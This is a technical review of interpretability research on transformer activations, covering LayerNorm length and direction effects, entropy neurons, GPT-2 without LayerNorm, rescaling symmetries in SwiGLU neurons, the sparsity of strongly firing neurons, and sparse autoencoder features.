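If a vector has length 20 and the distance is 5, the length change gives a vector of length 25 or 15, and the direction change turns the vector by 14.4 degrees. Vardhan and Teja made these changes at every token in each of layers 8 to 15. They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and tested subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences, where one sentence has, for example, "The dogs run" and the other has "The dogs runs". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Without the changes, the loss was 4.107 and the agreement accuracy was 89.5%.

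| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length change | Rise in loss, direction change | Ratio | Agreement accuracy, length change | Agreement accuracy, direction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

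The results for loss are what we would expect from the algebra. Increasing a vector's length from 20 to 21 doesn't change the next block's input, but it reduces the effect of later updates by about 5%. Rotating the vector by the same distance changes the next block's input immediately.

More surprisingly, length changes damaged agreement more than direction changes did. Vardhan and Teja report no agreement scores at the distance with the largest loss ratio, 42.9. At a distance of 5, the smallest with both measurements, direction changes raised the loss 5.4 times as much as length changes did, but they lowered agreement accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 20.4 for length changes. The two measures can differ in this way because the agreement test only compares two sentences. A change that makes both sentences much less probable raises the loss but need not affect which one scores higher.

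Vardhan and Teja suggest that length matters for agreement because it encodes how deep a word lies in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The correlation between length and depth was 0.142, so length accounts for about 2% of the variation in depth. Changing the vectors' lengths reduced the correlation to 0.036, while changing their directions reduced it only to 0.126. This is weak evidence that the model uses length to track grammar, since randomly rescaling the vectors would weaken any correlation with their length, whether or not the model relied on it.

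More simply, some of the length changes may in effect have destroyed the direction too. Shrinking a vector of length 15 by 15 leaves nothing, and shrinking it by 20, the largest distance tested, reverses it. Even at a distance of 5, repeated reductions across the eight layers could leave a vector so short that the next updates overwhelm what it contained. Multiplying every vector once by a fixed factor, such as 0.8 or 1.25, would avoid this problem.

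#### Restoring part of the model

Vardhan and Teja then tried to trace how the damage spreads. They saved the outputs of the normalisation steps in layers 8 to 15 from an undisturbed run and inserted them into the disturbed run. This undid 29.9% of the rise in loss from length changes and 13.7% of the rise from direction changes. Inserting saved attention outputs instead undid 15.2% of the rise from length changes and 28.4% of the rise from direction changes. They conclude that length acts partly through normalisation and direction partly through attention.

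They suggest that the remaining 70% or so of the damage passes through MLP blocks and the residual stream. In the normalisation experiment, however, the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 15 received undisturbed inputs, so they cannot have passed on the rest of the damage. It must have stayed in the residual stream and reached the blocks after layer 15, because the inserted vectors did not correct the stream's altered balance between old content and new updates.

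#### Results in other models

At a distance of 2, direction changes did 23.2 times as much damage as length changes in Pythia 410M, 56.8 times as much in Pythia 1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT 1.3B. In OPT, though, restoring attention helped more after length changes than after direction changes. In TinyLlama 1.1B, the only tested model that uses RMSNorm, the ratio was 0.2, so length changes did about five times as much damage.

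Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation may explain the reversal in TinyLlama. But RMSNorm discards a vector's length as completely as LayerNorm does, and TinyLlama differs from Pythia in other ways too. A fixed distance δ is also a larger fraction of a short vector than of a long one, so the typical vector length in each model could affect the ratio. Setting δ to a fixed percentage of each vector's length would test this.

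All of these models are small, and agreement is only one part of grammar. The rotations were also in random directions. A rotation of the same size towards a direction the model uses, such as one that distinguishes singular from plural subjects, could have a very different effect.

### Neurons that lower confidence by lengthening the vector

Some neurons in the last MLP block have long output vectors but barely change the logits directly. Two groups of researchers noticed such neurons in GPT-2, and one named them entropy neurons. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities p over the possible next tokens, and is low when the model is confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later worked out how these neurons affect entropy in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

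They first applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. The decomposition finds perpendicular input directions and how strongly the matrix responds to each. The matrix hardly responds to about a dozen of the 768 directions, although it has enough outputs to respond to all of them. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those dozen directions.

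Suppose the last residual vector has a part of length 12 that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular part of length 5 that it hardly reads, so the total length is √(12² + 5²) = 13. If an entropy neuron lengthens the second part to 16, the total length becomes 20. The final normalisation divides the vector by a number proportional to its total length, so the first part ends up 13/20, or 65%, as long as it would have been without the neuron.

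If the normalisation has no offsets, every logit shrinks by the same factor. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.6, 1.3 and 0. If these were the only three tokens in the vocabulary, their probabilities would change from 87%, 12% and 2% to 74%, 20% and 6%, and the entropy would rise from 0.44 to 0.70. The most likely token stays the same, but the model is less confident in it.

Stolfo and colleagues suspected from the size of these neurons' weights that the neurons mattered. Weight decay penalises long output vectors, so training would probably not have kept them unless they were useful. But this only suggested that the neurons had some function, and identifying it required an intervention.

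#### Freezing the normalisation scale

Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss in two ways. To measure the total effect, they let the final LayerNorm recalculate its standard deviation from the altered vector. To measure the direct effect, they kept the standard deviation from the original run, so the neuron could affect the logits only through the projection of its output by the unembedding matrix. Because these neurons are in the last block, no later block could compensate for the change.

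In the example, removing the neuron's contribution shortens the vector from 20 to 13. The top logit then rises from 2.6 back to 4 if the normalisation recalculates its scale, but the logits don't change if the scale is frozen at its original value.

The experiment used GPT-2 Small and 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. The normalisation scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect came from changing the logits directly. The name "entropy neuron" therefore covers a mixture of mechanisms.

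The strength of the mechanism may depend on how developers train the model. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero. In the version trained with dropout, the directions that least affect the unembedding matrix's output had even less effect. The researchers hypothesise that dropout encourages entropy neurons, but they did not test this by comparing the neurons in the two versions.

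#### When an entropy neuron fires

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. It hedges the model's predictions by lowering its confidence. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its mean and measured how the loss changed on individual tokens. The loss usually fell slightly where GPT-2's prediction was right, but it could rise sharply where GPT-2 was confident and wrong.

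When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 can copy the second occurrence from the first and becomes very confident in its predictions. Neuron 2378 also becomes more active during the second occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that the neuron is activated partly by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They disabled these heads by making them attend only to the first token, where they would contribute little. Disabling one head lowered the neuron's activation substantially, and disabling two more brought it close to its level on unrepeated text.

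Models can also lower their confidence without changing the length of the vector. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that change the logits directly, moving the predictions closer to overall word frequencies in the training text. In Pythia 410M, one such neuron does this by suppressing common words, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them too often.

### Training a model to work without LayerNorm

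If models use the normalisation scale to regulate confidence, they might perform badly without it. Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation that LayerNorm calculates for each token with a fixed value for each normalisation step, averaged over a few texts. The length of a vector then affects the next block's input, which doubles if the vector doubles.

Replacing every standard deviation with a constant at once broke the model beyond repair. One difficulty is that the first token's vector is much longer than the others, so a constant suited to ordinary tokens would make that token's input to the next block many times larger than usual. Heimersheim instead removed one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each removal, using a separate constant for the first token and the end-of-text marker until near the end.

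The procedure took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that Heimersheim fine-tuned the same way but with LayerNorm left in place. On a broader collection of text, the difference was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

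Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. During fine-tuning, they penalised differences in residual vector length between tokens. The table gives the loss on a collection of text after they removed passages containing tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
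|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm slightly worsens GPT-2's performance, and further fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference. Baroni and colleagues' results show that GPT-2 can learn to do without LayerNorm, but they don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. A model may still use a mechanism that it could learn to replace, and the entropy neurons do use LayerNorm.

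Normalisation also limits how extreme a model's predictions can be. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 residual coordinates, so if every gain is 1 and there are no offsets, the normalised vector has a length of √1600 = 40. A logit can then be no larger than 40 times the length of the corresponding token's vector in the unembedding matrix. If LayerNorm divides by a constant instead, the logits have no such limit.

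This difference had large effects in three of 10,000 unfiltered test passages, which contained unusual characters such as tabs and form feeds. On some tokens in these passages, the loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was as high as five million. Its average loss over the whole test set was 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original model, although the median losses were nearly the same.

#### What changes at the first token

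Removing LayerNorm prevented a large increase in the length of the first token's residual vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, close to ten times that of other tokens' vectors. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The penalty on differences in length encouraged this, but Baroni and colleagues also saw the change in runs without the penalty.

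The share of attention heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with the evidence from models trained from scratch that attention sinks can survive without massive activations.

#### What happens to the entropy neurons

Removing LayerNorm also directly tests Stolfo and colleagues' explanation. If entropy neurons work by changing the scale of the final normalisation, they should stop working when that scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after LayerNorm was removed. In both versions, the neurons' output vectors were long and lay mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

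Replacing all three neurons' activations with their means lowered the entropy of the original model's predictions by more than 3% but changed its loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation had no measurable effect on either, even though the neurons looked the same by the criteria used to identify them. In the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm, the neurons still had an effect, though it was weaker than in the original, so fine-tuning alone explains part of the decline.

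The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm, its entropy fell to the level of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons had the opposite effect on confidence to that seen in the smaller models, so the explanation from GPT-2 Medium may not hold for the whole GPT-2 family.

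### What a constant scale does for attribution methods

Splitting a logit into one term for each component, with the scale of the final normalisation held constant, is called direct logit attribution. Let r be the final residual vector, c the part that one component wrote, w the unembedding vector for a token, and σ(r) the scale that the final normalisation computes from r. Leaving aside gains, offsets and the subtraction of the mean, the component's term is

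c · w / σ(r).

If one actually removes c from the final vector, the scale changes too, and the logit falls by

r · w / σ(r) − (r − c) · w / σ(r − c).

The two expressions agree only if σ(r − c) equals σ(r). An entropy neuron is an extreme case where they differ. In the earlier example, c · w is zero for every token, so direct logit attribution assigns the neuron no effect, but removing it raises the top logit from 2.6 to 4.

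Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary attention heads in GPT-2 Small by calculating both quantities for the correct next token over 1,000 passages. The average difference between them was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It was 58% in the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm, and zero in the model without LayerNorm because the scale there is constant.

The 49% figure may overstate the problem for studies that compare two tokens. A change of scale multiplies every logit by the same factor. If two logits are −80 and −82, shrinking them by 1% shifts each by about 0.8 but changes the difference between them only from 2 to 1.98. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much of the error affects conclusions about which token a component favours.

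Heimersheim argues that researchers who hold the scale constant in their analyses probably don't miss much, because GPT-2 adapts so easily to constant scales. Entropy neurons are a clear exception. Stolfo and colleagues found that holding the scale constant hides most of what these neurons do in several models. It is safer to compute a component's effect twice, once with the scale held constant and once with it recalculated. If the results differ, the component acts partly by changing the length of the vector.

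Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. Instead of rerunning the model for each component, it multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused many of the method's errors, because lengthening a vector does not change its normalised form. The gradient through a normalisation step is therefore zero along the vector's own direction, and the approximation can badly misjudge large changes.

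Baroni and colleagues compared the approximation with real activation patching on 480 prompts, changing the residual vector before each layer of GPT-2 Small. The approximation was about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. They conclude that most of the error comes from the model's other non-linear steps. The attention softmax and the non-linear functions in the MLP blocks remain when LayerNorm is removed, and a gradient measured at one point can poorly predict how they respond to a large change.

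## Strongly firing MLP neurons: how much of a model's output they account for

The case for paying attention to large activations is strongest for the hidden neurons of an MLP block. Unlike residual coordinates, these neurons are not an arbitrary basis, and doubling a neuron's activation doubles what it adds to the residual stream. In late 2026, several groups found that a great deal of a language model's behaviour depends on its strongest neuron activations. However, a neuron's activation has no fixed unit, so comparing activations between neurons is risky.

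### How a gated neuron works

The neurons with two input vectors in the Llama and Qwen families follow a gated design called SwiGLU. If g and u are these two vectors, known as the gate vector and the up vector, and x is the normalised residual vector, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector. Suppose g · x is 3 and u · x is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts w from the stream rather than adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that strong activations can therefore have either sign. A researcher who collects only the highest values may miss half of what a neuron does.

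SiLU gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, never below about −0.28. If g · x = −1 and u · x = −2, the activation is SiLU(−1) × (−2) ≈ 0.54, which is small and positive. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which the small negative values matter, though researchers often treat SiLU as if it were zero for all negative inputs.

### Rescaling a neuron without changing the model

Multiply a neuron's up vector by a positive number c and divide its output vector by c. The activation becomes c times as large, but the neuron's contribution stays the same:

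(ca) · (w/c) = aw.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes this symmetry for SwiGLU neurons. With c = 10, the neuron in the example would have an activation of 57 instead of 5.7, and the model would still give the same output for every text. The gate vector can't be rescaled in the same way, because SiLU is not proportional to its input. Multiplying g · x by 10, from 0.3 to 3, multiplies SiLU(g · x) by about 17, from 0.17 to 2.86.

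Even the sign of an activation is a convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both u and w turns every positive activation negative but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 adds twice as much to the stream as one with an activation of 10 and an output vector of length 0.1. Rescaling the first neuron with c = 40 would give it an activation of 20 and an output vector of length 0.1, so it would also rank first by activation. The single input vector of a ReLU neuron can be rescaled in the same way. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) notes that rescaling each ReLU neuron by its own factor can produce any ranking by activation variance.

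Rankings that depend on scale can have serious consequences when engineers use them to decide what to delete. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes the size of the gradients but not the model's output. Kim used this rescaling to make two versions of ELECTRA, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and pruned 22 heads from each by gradient size. The two versions made identical predictions before pruning, but four of the heads chosen for pruning were different, and the pruned models' accuracies were 50.9% and 94.8%.

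Weight decay keeps the scales in a trained model from being completely arbitrary. If a neuron's u is multiplied by c and its w is divided by c, the penalty on them is proportional to c²|u|² + |w|²/c². When |u| = 4 and |w| = 1, this sum is 17 at c = 1, and setting c = ½ reduces it to 8 by making both lengths 2. Training with weight decay therefore tends to even out the two lengths. In eight public models, Kim found that balancing paired blocks of weights required rescaling by factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, though individual neurons within those blocks could be less balanced. Some quantisation methods deliberately move scale from activations into weights, so a compressed copy of a model may have different activations from the original.

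Comparing the activations of one neuron on different texts avoids the problem. If a neuron's activation is 6 on one word and 3 on another, it adds twice as much to the stream on the first word, whatever c is. Comparisons between neurons have to take the output vector into account, and researchers have done this in several ways:

| Score for each neuron | Always 5 | Alternates between 5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
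| Mean activation × output length | 5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute activation × output length | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of activation × squared output length | 0 | 25 |

The two right-hand columns show the scores of imaginary neurons with an output vector of length 1. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first score, without its sign, to look for neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses the second, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* the third. Rescaling affects none of the scores, but they differ on whether a neuron that always adds the same vector counts as important. They also measure only what a neuron adds to the residual stream. The entropy neurons in GPT-2, for example, add long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

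### Removing all but the strongest activations

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are far easier to understand than most of the field believed. The following month, the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, tested how many neuron activations a model needs for each token.

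Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks contains many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a rule that ranks neurons by raw activation. For each layer and token, the rule keeps the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and sets the rest to zero. Because it uses only raw activation, it ignores the length of the neurons' output vectors. In a rescaled copy of the model, it would keep different neurons and might do far more damage.

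The main finding still holds, because these 320 neurons preserve most of the model's performance regardless of how they were found. Ranking neurons by activation times the length of their output vectors might find a smaller set. But the claim that the most strongly activated neurons are the most important is true of this model only if its neurons' output vectors have broadly similar lengths.

The result could have been different, because many weak contributions can add up. Suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 1, the other 3,776 have an activation of 0.05, and every output vector has length 1. If the output vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong neurons add a vector of length about 18 and the weak ones a vector of length about 3. If the weak neurons' vectors all pointed the same way, their sum would have length about 189. The small rise in loss is evidence that the weak activations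 in Qwen do not reinforce each other to this extent.

Tigges and colleagues describe the rise as modest. If the loss were 2.00, a 2.9% increase would bring it to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Heimersheim's estimate for GPT-2 Small suggests that a model can become noticeably less capable when its loss rises by a few hundredths, though the relationship may differ in larger models.

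Average loss can also hide worse performance on harder tasks. Part of the paper is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", which implies that the basic rule had impaired it. The term fits activations where both dot products are negative, like the 0.54 in the earlier example. Most of these are small because SiLU never outputs less than about −0.28, so a rule based on size would tend to discard them. If the model needs them to reason, some weak activations matter more than their size suggests.

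Tigges and colleagues also compared strong and weak activations of the same neuron. They found that neurons have most of their effect on later parts of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This comparison does not depend on scale, since multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 10 leaves their percentiles unchanged. The strongest activations were also the easiest to describe precisely.

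### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

The 2.9% figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need to keep their loss from rising by more than the same amount. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all of their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

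| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the view that a minority of neurons accounts for most of a model's output. This may not make larger models easier to understand, because someone explaining a prediction by reading neurons would have 286,000 to consider in the largest Gemma model, compared with 14,000 in the smallest. Most of these neurons may be irrelevant to any particular question about the prediction, though, because the test requires the model to preserve its probabilities on all kinds of text.

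inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact and did not count its neurons. Including them raises the share that the rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18% of the neurons active on a token. These percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer, all of which the rule keeps. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. So the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

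### Which texts make a neuron fire

Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and looking for what they have in common. Rescaling the neuron by a positive factor doesn't change the result, since the passages stay in the same order. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons. Tigges and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. If the text rarely mentions tornadoes, those passages might never appear among the top examples.

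A neuron's highest activations also show only part of what it responds to. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron in Qwen3-32B that responds to the *Titanic*. It fires more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An automated tool reported that the neuron also had unrelated functions, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

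Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in this model have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Looking only at strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

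Earlier studies had found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well a person could interpret neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools probably explain part of the difference, but the models and the definitions of "interpretable" have also changed, so the figures can't be compared directly to measure progress.

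A stronger test of a label is whether it predicts how the neuron behaves on new text. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions of them, which they then tested in three ways:

- A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- It also predicted strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the neuron's real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
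- From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the test easy, because even a description as vague as "American places" would help distinguish passages about Colorado from most random passages. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would make a better test. The second result is the most informative of the three, because it depends on the strength of the activations as well as their presence, and because it measures an effect on the model's output. The third shows that even the top example in 10 billion tokens can activate a neuron far less than other inputs would.

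In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests repeating the tests on unusual ones, including random gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts and jailbreak attempts. Researchers who study neurons for safety are most interested in what models do in unfamiliar situations, where labels based on ordinary text may fail.

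In a mixture of experts, the router also limits which texts a neuron receives. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. When they grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, the neurons in two models looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, which inneratom-ai have not yet tested and where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

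### What a neuron adds when it fires

A neuron can have the same effect on apparently unrelated texts, because its output vector never changes. Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's predictions. It does this for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention "John". A researcher who compared only the texts that activate it might conclude that the neuron mixes two unrelated concepts.

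The same neuron shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector. A list of its highest positive activations would leave out these cases.

Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, and the neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

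A neuron that fires strongly can weaken the direction that triggered it. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. Some neurons, which they call enrichment neurons, add more of the direction they respond to, while depletion neurons subtract from it. For example, if a residual vector points towards "review" as the next word, a depletion neuron for that direction fires strongly and makes "review" less likely. Enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion. The texts that activate the two types would look alike, so a label based on those texts would not show which effect a neuron has.

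A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used both kinds of information to choose neurons for practical tasks. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods.

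### Finding the neurons behind one answer

Preserving a model's predictions on all text takes thousands of neurons, but a particular choice between two words can depend on far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They measured the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms.

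They scored each neuron much as attribution patching does, multiplying the change in its activation between the two openings by the gradient of the logit difference. A neuron whose activation rises from 0.2 to 1.2, with a gradient of 0.8, scores 0.8, while one whose activation is 50 in both openings scores zero. Rescaling a neuron does not change its score, because multiplying its activation by c divides its gradient by c.

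Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all other neurons to their average activations. With about 200 neurons kept, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost unchanged. Setting only those 200 to their averages almost eliminated the preference. The rest of the model, including attention, ran normally, so these neurons do not handle agreement alone.

Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many individual coordinates of the vector that each MLP block adds to the residual stream as they needed neurons. Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoder features with these coordinates instead of with neurons, which made neurons seem less suitable for this kind of analysis than they are. Measured by their activations, neurons did about as well as the features.

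The results also depended on how gradients were calculated. The best came from RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of SiLU constant when computing the gradient, so a neuron that acts mainly by changing the normalisation scale would get too low a score. Arora and colleagues guarded against errors in the scores by running all the final tests on the unmodified model.

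They also studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as finding the state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

#### How many of the selected neurons are necessary

In a similar demonstration from Goodfire's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but removing a group of 18 neurons changes its answer to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller models and other neurons to investigate what such a result can establish.

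In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This looks like good evidence that the 12 neurons help the model recall capitals.

But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. Their typical activation was 2.53, only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. The model's output depended on these neurons being active, but they carried no detectable information about which country the question was about. Zeroing them removed something close to a constant, as it does with massive activations. A score that multiplies the activation by the gradient can rank such neurons highly, whereas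 Arora and colleagues' comparison of paired sentences would score them close to zero.

Yavuz's second experiment tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions like the riddle. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. But part of the effect was general disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the preference for the correct answer.

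A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama 3.2 1B and seven in Gemma 3 1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preferred answer. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might mistake it for the mechanism behind the answer.

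## Sparse autoencoder features: strong response against effect on the output

Researchers can divide a model's activations into features instead of neurons by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They usually find the feature for a concept by checking which features respond strongly to it, and may then adjust that feature to change the model's behaviour. Several studies have tested whether the features that respond most strongly also have the most effect on the output.

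### How an SAE assigns an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For a residual vector x, the encoder gives feature i the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors wᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets b and cᵢ are the SAE's own weights. On any one token, nearly all the activations are zero. As with a neuron, each feature contributes its activation times a fixed vector. But the original model never computes fᵢ, so researchers typically ablate a feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the residual vector.

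The unit of an activation depends on the length of the decoder vector dᵢ. An activation of 5 on the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, contributes (3, 4), and so does an activation of 0.5 on (6, 8), which has length 10.

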